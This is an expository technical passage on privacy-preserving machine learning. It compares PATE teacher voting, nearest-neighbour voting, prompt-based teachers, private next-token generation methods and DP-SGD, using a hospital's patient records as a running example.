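Research on data poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters training examples to change a model's predictions, provides further evidence about networks trained on shards. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against poisoning by training networks on disjoint shards and taking a majority vote. The first stage of PATE does the same but adds noise to the vote counts.

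The method gives each prediction a certificate, a number of training images an attacker could add or remove without changing the prediction. Each image affects only one network. If that network switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, the vote gap shrinks by two. A certificate for $r$ images therefore requires a gap of at least $2r$ votes, so the published certificates also show how strongly networks trained on small shards agree.

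Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels. In this version, each network learns from all the images but sees only the labels in its own shard. The table shows how many changes they could certify for at least half of the test images, and the vote gap this implies.

| Dataset | Whole images split | Implied gap | Only labels split | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
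| MNIST | over 500 | over 1,000 | over 600 | over 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 18 | over 300 | over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 40 | 176 | 352 |

A gap of over 1,000 votes on MNIST requires more than 1,000 networks, which leaves fewer than 60 training images for each. Even so, one digit clearly won the vote on at least half of the test images. Under PATE's worst-case accounting, 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ require a gap of 877 votes, which many MNIST images would meet.

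On CIFAR-10, the implied gap is only 18 votes, fewer than the 28 needed for a single label at $\varepsilon = 1$, so poor settings alone don't explain why PATE failed for Zhu and colleagues. When Levine and Feizi split only the labels, the gap rose to over 600. CIFAR-10 networks evidently need many images to learn useful features, but relatively few labels after that. Malek and colleagues could use 800 teachers on CIFAR-10 because they too protected only the labels. A hospital usually can't protect only the labels, because the X-rays themselves are private.

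Levine and Feizi got the most accurate vote when every network started training from a different random seed, which made the networks' outputs less correlated. A hospital can do the same without affecting privacy, as long as it chooses the seeds without looking at the data.

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used a version with 1.28 million images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network trained on all the images reached 52.5% accuracy. They tested ensembles of 3 to 16 networks and concluded that the number of networks a dataset can support without losing accuracy is roughly its size divided by the sample complexity of the task. In the theory of subsample-and-aggregate, a dataset of $n$ records likewise supports $n/N$ shards, where $N$ is the sample complexity.

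Sixteen networks are very few for privacy. Even if they all agree, a gap of 16 votes allows an $\varepsilon$ no lower than about 1.8 for a single label, with the same safety margin of four standard deviations. More than a million images may therefore be too few for PATE if the task is hard and every network is trained from scratch.

The amount of computation is manageable. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, reasoning that a small shard doesn't need a large network. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, but PATE's teachers only have to label the student's training set.

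*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data differently, using each example to train several networks. This gives stronger certificates against poisoning, but it doesn't help a noisy vote. If each patient's record goes to two teachers, every teacher has twice as much data, but one patient can now change two votes. The hospital needs twice the noise and therefore twice as many teachers, which leaves each teacher with the same amount of data as before.

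*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that training on disjoint shards is within a constant factor of the best possible defence against poisoning when the networks learn from as few examples as the task allows. If this is right, a better learning procedure would help more than a better way of splitting the data. The conjecture doesn't by itself settle what is possible under differential privacy.

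### Rare classes and minority groups

Average accuracy can hide a severe drop in accuracy for a small group. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) trained PATE on MNIST with 5,000 images of most digits but only 500 eights, using 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250 teachers. Ten teachers gave the best results. With 250, accuracy on eights was close to zero.

With 250 shards, each teacher had an average of two eights, compared with 20 of each other digit. If the images were assigned at random, about 34 of the teachers had no eights. Those teachers could never vote correctly on an eight, and most of the others had only a few to learn from.

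Voting can make this worse, as in the earlier example with three equally good rules. If 40% of the teachers recognise a particular eight but 45% mistake it for a three, the vote is almost always wrong. This would explain how accuracy could fall to nearly zero, although Uniyal and colleagues attribute the fall simply to teachers having too few training examples.

Their SVHN results are harder to interpret. They kept half as many eights as other digits, and accuracy on eights was below 5% for both PATE and DP-SGD, and close to zero with 100 teachers. Yet each of those 100 teachers had 25 eights, about as many as Papernot and colleagues' MNIST teachers had of any digit. The teachers were 18-layer networks trained on only about 475 images each, so they may have performed poorly in general.

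On MNIST, PATE with 50 teachers was still about twice as accurate as DP-SGD on eights, the rare digit, at the same $\varepsilon$, for values from 0.5 to 15. Uniyal and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's noise drowns out the few gradients from rare examples at every step, whereas PATE's teachers train without noise. They also suggest that diverse teachers cancel some of each other's biases. They didn't test either explanation separately, and PATE's student had the advantage of public images.

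Small shards are a bigger problem in a hospital, where some diseases are rare. Suppose 120 of 60,000 patients have a rare disease, and the hospital trains 877 teachers to get 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$. At most 120 teachers have a case in their training data. Even if all of them classify the disease correctly, the other 757 vote for something else, so the correct diagnosis can win only if those votes are spread across many other diagnoses. A single network trained on all the data would have all 120 cases in its training set.

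Some of this loss is unavoidable with any private method. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, cite a proof by Sanyal and coauthors that no private learning algorithm can be highly accurate for minority groups when the data has a long tail of rare cases. A method that protects every individual can't rely heavily on a handful of people. Splitting the data adds to the problem because most teachers may see too few examples of a rare group to learn anything about it.

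Group size is only one cause of unequal accuracy. Tran and Fioretto compared a student trained on noisy votes with one trained on the same votes without noise. They found that the noise harms groups more when their members are close to the boundary between two classes, where the teachers disagree and the noise changes more labels. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, also warn against blaming unequal accuracy on unbalanced data alone.

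More teachers make the vote less sensitive to noise. In Tran and Fioretto's experiment on credit card data, larger ensembles narrowed the difference between groups and at first raised accuracy. But very large ensembles can lower accuracy again, because each teacher has less data. Their measure of unfairness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares two students that learn from the same teachers. A group that every teacher misclassifies therefore appears to suffer no harm from privacy.

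Tran and Fioretto recommend training the student on the noisy share of votes for each label instead of just the winning label. After a vote of 80 to 70, the shares show that the case is uncertain, whereas a single label would look certain even if it were wrong. In their tests on credit data and photographs of faces, this reduced the differences between groups without lowering accuracy. The method doesn't require the hospital to know which group anyone belongs to.

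Under worst-case accounting, releasing the vote shares gives no higher $\varepsilon$ than releasing the winning label, because the noise already protects every count. But a hospital that publishes the shares can't use PATE's data-dependent accounting, which lowers $\varepsilon$ when teachers agree but applies only if the hospital releases nothing except a very likely winner. The fairer labels could therefore have a much higher $\varepsilon$ than this accounting would give for winning labels alone.

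### Voting without splitting the data

Private-kNN uses the private records themselves as voters, so it doesn't need teachers. For example, to label a public X-ray, a hospital finds the most similar private X-rays and counts their diagnoses.

1. It draws a random sample of the private records, including each with probability $\gamma$.
2. It finds the $k$ records in the sample that are closest to the public X-ray, comparing features of the images instead of raw pixels.
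3. It applies PATE's Confident aggregator to their votes, which skips contested queries, and draws a new sample before releasing a label.

If a patient with one record joins the dataset, that record can displace at most one of the $k$ neighbours. Two vote counts then change by at most one each, as when a PATE teacher switches its vote. But the hospital can use 300 or 800 voters without training that many networks, and it can draw them all from the whole dataset.

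The random sampling also strengthens privacy. A patient's record can't affect the answer when it isn't in the sample, so a query's $\varepsilon$ falls roughly in proportion to $\gamma$. Zhu and colleagues calculated the privacy loss from deciding whether to skip each of 8,192 queries. With PATE's accounting it was 5.67. Sampling a quarter of the records each time reduced it to 1.31, and a tighter analysis of what a pass or fail reveals reduced it to 1.04. The same analysis lowers ordinary PATE's loss from 5.67 to 4.43.

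The method depends on good features. On SVHN, Zhu and colleagues started with a simple, hand-designed description of the edges in each image, and the neighbours' votes were 82.5% accurate on the queries that passed the check. A student trained on those labels reached 86.6% accuracy. They then used the student's features to search for neighbours again, which raised the vote's accuracy to 94.4% and the second student's to 91.6%. Reusing the private student's features adds nothing to the privacy loss.

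| Task | Non-private accuracy | PATE | Private-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.8% | 91.6% at $\varepsilon = 4.96$ | 91.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.49$ |
| CelebA | 89.5% | 84.4% at $\varepsilon = 3.31$ | 85.2% at $\varepsilon = 1.24$ |
| Market1501 | 92.1% | 85.6% at $\varepsilon = 1.41$ | 89.2% at $\varepsilon = 1.38$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | below 50% at $\varepsilon$ far above 10 | 70.8% at $\varepsilon = 2.92$ |

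On CIFAR-10, avoiding the split raised accuracy by more than 20 points. But Private-kNN was still nearly 10 points less accurate than the non-private network, so small shards are not the only reason private learning is difficult on this dataset.

The comparison on Market1501 also favours Private-kNN because its guarantee covers only one image, whereas PATE's covers all of a person's images. Each person in the dataset has roughly 16 to 20 images, so the values of $\varepsilon$ in the table don't describe the same protection. On SVHN, some of the improvement may also come from the student's newer semi-supervised training method.

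Rare classes also remain a problem. On CIFAR-10, Private-kNN sampled a fifth of the records, used 300 neighbours and set the threshold at 210 votes. A class with fewer than about 1,050 private examples would typically have fewer than 210 in the sample, so it couldn't reach the threshold unless the noise raised its count, however distinctive its images were. A hospital could use fewer neighbours, but it would have to reduce the noise too.

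A later method, Ind-KNN (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *"Private Prediction Strikes Back!" Private Kernelized Nearest Neighbors with Individual Rényi Filter*), tracks each record's privacy loss separately. It uses the fact that most records are not close to a given query and so contribute nothing to its answer. If a record adds a weight of $w$ to the vote and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, its Rényi privacy loss at order $\lambda$ is $\lambda w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is zero when $w = 0$. Once a record has used up its privacy budget, the method excludes it from later queries.

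For this to work, the number of neighbours has to vary. If the method always used exactly 300, removing one would bring in another record, which would also affect the answer. Ind-KNN instead weights records by their similarity to the query, without a fixed number of neighbours. For 2,000 queries on CIFAR-10 at 96.0% accuracy, it needed an $\varepsilon$ of 2.0, compared with 4.1 for Private-kNN. The 2020 network reached only 80.5% without privacy, so most of the progress between the two papers presumably came from better features.

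Nearest-neighbour voting also makes it easier to delete a patient's data. PATE has to retrain one teacher before it can answer new queries, but Ind-KNN only has to remove the record. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a linear model trained with noisy gradients had an $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 if it was trained once, but 6.2 if it was retrained after each of 20 changes to the data.

*Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) keeps an individual privacy account for each example that a language model receives in its prompt, and drops a record when its budget is about to run out. Individual accounts work best for common cases, where queries can be spread over many similar records. The record of a patient with a rare disease may be one of the few relevant neighbours for every query about that disease, so it could be among the first to be dropped.

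## Teachers built from pretrained language models

A network trained from scratch on a small shard has to learn general features, such as edges and shapes, as well as the task itself. On CIFAR-10, small shards apparently held too few images for that. A pretrained language model has already learned general abilities from a huge collection of text, so it can often learn a new task from a handful of examples. A hospital that uses such a model can give each teacher a tiny shard.

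Pretraining greatly reduces $N$, the number of records each teacher needs, in $n = kN$, but privacy still determines $k$, the number of shards. For 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$, PATE's worst-case accounting requires 877 agreeing teachers. The hospital therefore needs 877,000 patients if each teacher needs 1,000 records, but only 877 if one record per teacher is enough. With one record each, the 8,602 teachers required at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would use about a seventh of a hospital's 60,000 patients.

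### Prompts as teachers

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, built teachers without any training. In their method, PromptPATE, every teacher is the same language model with a different private example in its prompt, the text that comes before the question. The prompt might be one film review labelled "positive", and the question a new review to label. These prompts also need protection, because the model's output can reveal the private example. Duan and colleagues' attack on GPT-3, prompted with a single example, distinguished that example from others with an average AUC of 0.84.

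Their main experiments used 200 teachers with one private example each, on a small version of GPT-3 called Babbage.

1. The teachers vote on labels for up to 500 public texts.
2. PATE's Confident aggregator adds noise to the votes and skips contested texts.
3. Each labelled public text becomes a candidate prompt for the student. The researchers test the candidates on other labelled public texts and publish the best one.

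The student is therefore the same model with one public example in its prompt. Choosing that example adds nothing to the privacy loss, because the choice uses only labels that are already differentially private. The table gives the accuracy on four tasks at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, with public texts from the same source as the private ones.

| Task | No example | Teachers' vote without noise | PromptPATE student | $\varepsilon$ | Best private example, no privacy |
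|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 76.3% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 93.8% |
| News topics, 4 labels | 62.0% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 78.2% |
| Question types, 6 labels | 40.7% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 58.7% |
| Wikipedia topics, 14 labels | 44.2% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 85.6% |

Accuracy on these tasks was 1.6 to 5.7 percentage points lower when the public texts came from a different source. Curie, a larger version of GPT-3, reached 92.3% accuracy on film reviews at $\varepsilon = 0.147$, so a better base model improved both accuracy and privacy. In a test on the Wikipedia task, the student stopped improving after about 100 queries.

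The reported values of $\varepsilon$ are not full guarantees, because they come from data-dependent accounting and so depend on the private votes. They are also surprisingly low for 200 teachers. Even with unanimous votes, the total for many labels at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ cannot fall below about 0.28 with the Rényi conversion given earlier, or about 0.18 with a tighter one. Four of the twelve totals in the paper are below 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with that accounting.

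The non-private baseline is also weak, because it too uses a single example. On the news task, *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small language model trained on all 120,000 real articles reaches 93.7%. The PromptPATE student is about 6 points below the best one-example prompt but 22 points below that model. A pretrained model can identify the task from a tiny shard, but a hospital with a lot of data may still lose much of that data's value.

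Duan and colleagues suggest that the teachers agree so often because they share one underlying model. Teachers that share a model probably also share many of its mistakes, which voting can't remove.

PromptPATE needs only the teachers' answers, so it works with commercial models whose weights are secret. But the company that runs such a model receives all the private examples, and the privacy guarantee covers only what the student's prompt reveals to others.

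### Why text is harder than a label

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. If the teachers vote on every token, each token is a query, so $T$ grows with the length of the text.

Suppose the hospital wants 200-token synthetic discharge notes that researchers can study instead of real ones. The table uses PATE's worst-case accounting at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, with a gap of four standard deviations as before.

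| Output | Queries | Noise in votes | Agreeing teachers | Patients per teacher, of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 7 | 28 | 2,143 |
| One note | 200 | 98 | 392 | 153 |
| 100 notes | 20,000 | 980 | 3,920 | 15 |
| 1,000 notes | 200,000 | 3,099 | 12,398 | 5 |

Five patients per teacher would be hopeless for a network trained from scratch, but a prompt can easily hold five notes.

These figures are too optimistic, because a large vocabulary gives noise more chances to lift a wrong token above the right one. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To keep the total chance of an error below 1% per generated token, the gap has to be about 7.4 standard deviations, which raises the requirement for 1,000 notes to about 23,000 teachers. If the hospital allows only 100 candidate tokens from a public list, 5.3 standard deviations are enough. Amin and colleagues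 report that Tang and coauthors used a list of this kind, and point out that the synthetic text then can't contain words that are common in the private data but rare elsewhere. In a hospital, those could include drug names.

Teachers can also split their votes even when their predictions are identical. "The patient was admitted with" has many reasonable continuations. Suppose ten are equally likely, and each of 1,000 teachers draws one at random. Each continuation then gets about 100 votes. *Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem. With $r$ equally good answers, each gets about $1/r$ of the votes, so the hospital needs about $r$ times as many teachers for one to stand out.

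If each teacher votes for its most likely token instead of drawing one at random, the votes split less, but the text loses variety. Releasing the winner distorts the output even with random draws. A token with half the leader's probability gets about half as many votes, so it almost never wins, although in ordinary text it should appear half as often as the leader.

### Mixing private and public predictions

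One solution is to combine the teachers' probabilities instead of counting their votes. SeqPATE (2022), the closest of these methods to PATE, averages the teachers' next-word probabilities, adds noise to the average, and trains a student on the result.

*Submix* (2022) fine-tunes models without noise on separate shards of the private text, then mixes their predictions with those of a public model, giving the fine-tuned models more weight when they agree. It protects only the predictions. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as the first private method for predicting tokens with models like GPT-2. Submix's privacy accounting depends on the actual predictions, so it can run out of privacy budget before it has answered the planned number of queries. Covering this case required a new definition of privacy.

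Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024) avoided that problem in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* with PMixED, a method that fixes the privacy loss of every token in advance.

1. Split the private text into $N$ shards and fine-tune a copy of a public model on each.
2. For each token, select a random subset of these teachers.
3. Mix each selected teacher's probabilities $p_i$ with the public model's probabilities $p_0$:
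$$\bar p_i = \lambda_i p_i + (1-\lambda_i)p_0.$$
Make $\lambda_i$ as large as possible while keeping the Rényi divergence between $\bar p_i$ and $p_0$ within a fixed limit.
4. Average the mixtures and draw one token from the result.

Suppose the public model gives "aspirin" a probability of 2% and a teacher gives it 40%. With $\lambda_i = 0.1$, the mixture gives it 5.8%. Each mixture is close to the public prediction and is only one part of the average, so removing a whole shard changes the average very little. The method needs no added noise, because drawing a token at random hides small changes in the probabilities.

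Flemings and colleagues used 80 teachers, each based on the smallest version of GPT-2. To save memory, they trained only a small set of extra weights for each teacher, equal to 0.11% of the model. For each token, they selected each teacher with 3% probability, which gives an average of 2.4 teachers. For about 9% of tokens, no teacher is selected and the prediction comes from the public model alone.

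The evaluation used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public model scored 38.63 and a model fine-tuned on all the private text without privacy scored 25.11. PMixED scored 31.95 at $\varepsilon = 8$, which is about half of the improvement from fine-tuning without privacy. But that $\varepsilon$ covers only 1,024 tokens, or about five of the hospital's notes. With 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 1.6 points higher.

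PMixED doesn't need a large vote gap, so it can work with fewer teachers, but stronger privacy moves its output closer to the public model's. For $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 4, its perplexity was close to the public model's, so the private text contributed almost nothing. Flemings and colleagues found that using more teachers with longer training generally helped, although they expect the shards to become too small with enough teachers.

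*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later version that saves privacy budget by using the public model for any token where the private and public predictions differ too much. Protecting these tokens would use a lot of the budget, but they are also where the private text could improve predictions the most.

### Synthetic notes from batches of prompts

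A hospital can generate synthetic notes without having every patient influence every token. Amin and colleagues divide the private texts into separate batches and use each batch to generate its own synthetic texts.

1. Assign each private note to a batch using a hash of the note, so that removing one note doesn't move any others.
2. Put each note in its own prompt, with a request for similar text, and run the model on all prompts in the batch.
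3. Collect the model's scores for every possible next token, called logits. Limit them to between $-c$ and $c$, and average them over the batch.
4. Draw a token with probability proportional to $e^{\bar z/\tau}$, where $\bar z$ is its average score, and add it to every prompt. A higher temperature $\tau$ makes the draw more random.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the text is complete.

The random draw in step 4 is an exponential mechanism, so it protects privacy without extra noise. In a batch of $s$ notes, one note can change an average score by at most $c/s$. For $r$ tokens, the total is

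$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2.$$

Each note is in only one batch, so the other batches add nothing to its privacy loss. The whole synthetic dataset therefore has the same privacy guarantee as one batch.

Amin and colleagues got good text with $c = 10$ and $\tau = 2$. At these settings, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, one synthetic note of 200 tokens needs a batch of about 380 real notes. A hospital with 60,000 notes can therefore produce about 160 synthetic ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each batch needs about 3,700 notes, and the hospital can produce only 16. The number of real notes needed for each synthetic one again grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$.

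The hospital can make its privacy budget last longer by not using it on obvious tokens. For each token, the method uses the sparse vector technique to check whether the batch's average prediction is close to the public prediction, which the same model makes without any private text. If it is, the method takes the token from the public prediction, which adds nothing to the privacy loss. The adaptive version of PMixED does the reverse, using the public model when the predictions are far apart.

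The saving is largest for text with a rigid format. Amin and colleagues generated film records in JSON, where brackets and field names are predictable. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, the method produced 94 records without free tokens, 81% of them valid JSON, and 893 records with free tokens, 96% of them valid. In highly structured data, as few as 20% of the tokens had to come from the private prediction.

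Earlier methods of this kind produced fewer than ten examples at a reasonable $\varepsilon$. This method produced between 2,500 and 200,000 for training classifiers, depending on the dataset and $\varepsilon$. On the news task, a version of GPT-3 with 64 synthetic examples in its prompt reached 78.7% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 75.3% with four real examples and 84.7% with 64 real examples. A private method limited to four examples would be unlikely to beat four real ones, so having more synthetic examples partly made up for their lower quality.

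The method may not transfer well to specialised text. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of private text generation, reports an attempt to apply a leading private prediction method to PsyTAR, a collection of patients' reviews of psychiatric drugs. None of the published noise settings produced coherent text, even at the lowest published temperature of 1.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 made the text coherent, but about 90% of the tokens were private, and the privacy budget ran out before the method had generated enough reviews to represent the dataset.

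Averaging can also work poorly when the texts in a batch are unrelated. If one note describes a broken hip and another describes asthma, their average prediction may fit neither. Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, put similar texts in the same batch. They computed the group centres from a public dataset based on Wikipedia, which uses none of the privacy budget. They used a small part of the budget, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, to find out which groups contain enough private texts.

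They also replaced the average score with the median. If most prompts in a batch give a token nearly the same score, adding or removing one prompt hardly moves the median. The table shows the results for news articles. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a whole resemble the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy is that of a classifier trained on the generated texts.

| Version | $\varepsilon$ | MAUVE | Accuracy |
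|---|---|---|---|
| Method from 2024 | 3 | 0.141 | 70.1% |
| With a different model version and a better prompt | 3 | 0.622 | 83.3% |
| With similar texts in each batch as well | 3 | 0.687 | 84.6% |
| With the median instead of the average as well | 1.32, data-dependent | 0.688 | 86.0% |
| Real articles | none | 0.872 | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement came from changes to the prompt and the model version, which have nothing to do with privacy. The new version was pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, and each prompt held two private examples instead of one. The $\varepsilon$ of 1.32 also isn't comparable with the others. It depends on both the private texts and the generated ones, so the hospital can't know or promise its value in advance.

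### Making teachers choose the same word

Hot PATE, a method by Cohen and colleagues, keeps PATE's voting but has all teachers use the same random numbers to draw their tokens.

For every token $j$ in the vocabulary, the system draws a random number $u_j$ from an exponential distribution and gives it to all teachers. If teacher $i$ assigns token $j$ the probability $p_j^{(i)}$, it votes for the token with the largest value of

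$$\frac{p_j^{(i)}}{u_j}.$$

Each teacher still votes for each token with the probability it assigns to that token, but two teachers with the same predictions always cast the same vote. In the example with ten equally likely continuations, all 1,000 teachers now choose the same one on each draw, and each continuation wins a tenth of the time. The hospital therefore gets both a clear majority and varied text.

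Two teachers with slightly different predictions usually vote for the same token. If the total variation distance between their distributions is $d$, meaning that a share $d$ of the probability is on different tokens, their votes match with probability $(1-d)/(1+d)$, which is 67% for $d = 0.2$.

Sharing the numbers doesn't affect privacy because they don't depend on the data. A patient's record still influences only one teacher and one vote, so the hospital can use any of PATE's methods for adding noise to the vote counts.

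Cohen and colleagues tested sampling with shared random numbers on 512 teachers, each a Llama model with ten written instructions in its prompt. The teachers' task was to write new instructions. At a point where many continuations made sense, no token ever got more than about 17% of the votes when the teachers drew tokens independently. When they used shared random numbers, several different tokens could each win at least half of the votes, on different draws.

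They also invented a task that couldn't have appeared in the pretraining data. Each of 10,000 prompts listed the numbers that someone on "planet Z" eats for breakfast: 100 numbers common to all prompts and one private number. The teachers had to name a breakfast number. With ordinary draws, the most popular number got about 3% of the votes. With shared random numbers, most draws had a winner with over 25%. To pass on a fifth of all votes, a hospital could require 2,000 votes per number with shared random numbers but at most 250 with ordinary draws, an eightfold difference in $\varepsilon$.

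These experiments counted votes at single steps of generation and used a vote threshold as a stand-in for $\varepsilon$, so they don't show how good a complete set of private notes would be. Hot PATE also needs the model's full probabilities or control over its random numbers, which a commercial service may not offer. The hospital can estimate the probabilities by querying each teacher repeatedly, which takes more computation but doesn't increase the privacy loss.

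Coordination can't make teachers agree when their predictions really differ. If the next token is part of a patient's identification number, each teacher predicts a different token. The vote should then fail, and the hospital can use a public prediction instead. Each token chosen by a successful vote still adds to the privacy loss, so the total is still large for long texts.

### Noise that depends on disagreement

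*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, September 2026) sets the noise according to how much the models disagree. It uses a different guarantee, PAC privacy, which treats the choice of training data as a random secret.

1. They drew 128 overlapping subsets from 2,064 private records, with every record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each subset.
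2. They chose one of the 128 models at random and kept the choice secret.
3. For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and all 128 models vote. They use shared random numbers, much as in Hot PATE.
4. The system adds noise to the secret model's vote in proportion to the disagreement and releases the token with the highest result. If all models agree, it adds no noise.

An attacker guessing whether a record was in the secret subset starts with a 50% chance of being right. PAC privacy limits the mutual information between the subset and the released tokens, which measures how much the tokens reveal about the subset on average. With a limit of $2^{-32}$ per token, the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens.

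All 128 models agreed on about 83% of tokens, so most tokens needed no noise. When each model voted for its most likely token, the system predicted 42.4% of tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the articles without privacy. The private system therefore kept about three quarters of the accuracy gained by fine-tuning. Running all 128 models together took only five times as long as running one.

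Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their system with PMixED. They set both to limit the success of membership inference to 73.1%, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$. Their system kept 98% of the benefit its models had without noise, whether it released a hundred tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% at a hundred tokens and 3% at a million. The small dataset put PMixED at a disadvantage by allowing at most 32 shards of reasonable size, whereas Flemings and colleagues had used 80.

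When the models always voted for their most likely token, the text fell into repetitive loops, and the share of unanimous votes rose from 83% for texts of 16 tokens to 96% for texts of 256. Bad text can therefore make the privacy loss look small in any method that relies on agreement.

PAC privacy is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, even when both give the same limit on membership inference. Differential privacy compares a dataset that contains a patient's record with one that doesn't. In the PAC system, the record is always among the 2,064 records, and 64 of the models have trained on it. The guarantee hides only whether the secret model is one of those 64.

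Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani demonstrated the difference by planting a token and forcing every model whose subset contained it to vote for it. With a limit of $2^{-16}$ per token, the system released the planted token about half the time, whether or not the secret model had trained on it. An attacker couldn't tell whether it had, but could still read the token. If only models trained on one patient's record would produce a token, differential privacy would allow its release with probability at most $\delta$.

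Mutual information also measures only average leakage. In the example with a million tokens, its limit is about 0.00023, while revealing the secret choice completely would leak $\ln 128$, or 4.85. A hypothetical system that published the secret once in 21,000 deployments and otherwise revealed nothing would satisfy the limit but violate differential privacy with $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

### Is the pretraining data really public?

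All of these methods treat the pretrained model as public, so $\varepsilon$ covers only the hospital's own records. But pretraining text often comes from the internet and can contain personal information. Flemings and colleagues treated GPT-2 as public, but they acknowledge that other researchers had already extracted such information from it.

Suppose a patient's story also appeared on a website, and the base model memorised it during pretraining. The teachers all share that model, so they may complete the story in the same way. PATE's data-dependent accounting would assign almost no privacy loss to releasing it. Amin and colleagues' method might take the tokens from the public prediction and assign no loss at all. Both results would be correct for the hospital's dataset, because removing the patient's record from it would hardly change the output. But the patient would be much more exposed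 than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests.

One defence of these methods is that $\varepsilon$ has always applied to a particular dataset. If anyone can already download the base model, it leaks regardless of what the hospital does, and $\varepsilon$ correctly limits what the hospital adds. Flemings and colleagues also note that private fine-tuning of public models relies on the same assumption, so the objection isn't specific to teachers. The defence is weaker if the base model isn't freely available and the hospital gives people access to it for the first time.

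Pretraining can also make experimental results too optimistic. A base model that has seen the test data, or similar text, may need fewer private examples than it would for unfamiliar data. The Wikipedia task that Duan and colleagues used clearly carries this risk, since Wikipedia is a standard source of pretraining text. A base model has probably seen far fewer hospital notes, because most are confidential.

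The evidence only partly answers this objection. On the Wikipedia task, accuracy was 44% without an example and 80% for the private student, so the model couldn't do the task well from pretraining alone. But the example may mainly have shown it which labels to use. Cohen and colleagues' breakfast numbers are better evidence, because no pretraining text could have contained the list. However, copying a number from a prompt is far easier than writing a realistic discharge note, and the model still output a number outside the list a quarter of the time. A more convincing test would use medical notes written after the base model's pretraining ended, and would also measure how well the model does on them without private examples.

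## PATE compared with adding noise to gradients

DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a single network on all the private data. At each training step, it limits how much each record can change the network and adds enough noise to hide that change. It is now the most widely used method of private deep learning.

### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD, like ordinary network training, uses gradients to adjust the network's weights. The gradient for one record is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to reduce the network's error on that record.

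1. Draw a random batch that includes each of the $n$ records with probability $B/n$, so that it has about $B$ records.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients by shortening any that is longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum, and divide by $B$:
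$$\tilde g = \frac1B\left[\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right].$$
5. Use $\tilde g$ to change the weights slightly.
6. Repeat for $T$ steps and compute the total privacy loss.

Clipping ensures that one record, however unusual, can change the sum by at most $C$. Each step therefore releases a sum with Gaussian noise, like a PATE vote, and the same Rényi rules give the total privacy loss. Random batches lower this total because a record has no effect on a step that leaves it out. The usual accounting assumes that an attacker sees every noisy gradient, so the hospital can publish the network at any stage of training.

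### How the noise depends on the data

The calculation is simplest if every batch contains the whole dataset. The total is then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

For 1,000 steps at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 155. Dividing by 60,000 records reduces the noise on each number to about $0.0026C$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is ten times as large, and the hospital would need ten times as many records to reduce it to the same level.

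That is little noise for one weight, but a network has many. If training changes $M$ weights, the total length of the noise, as a multiple of $C$, is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2MT\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}.$$

The table gives this multiple for 1,000 steps at $\varepsilon = 1$. The first row is for a hospital that trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, which maps 768 features to ten diagnoses.

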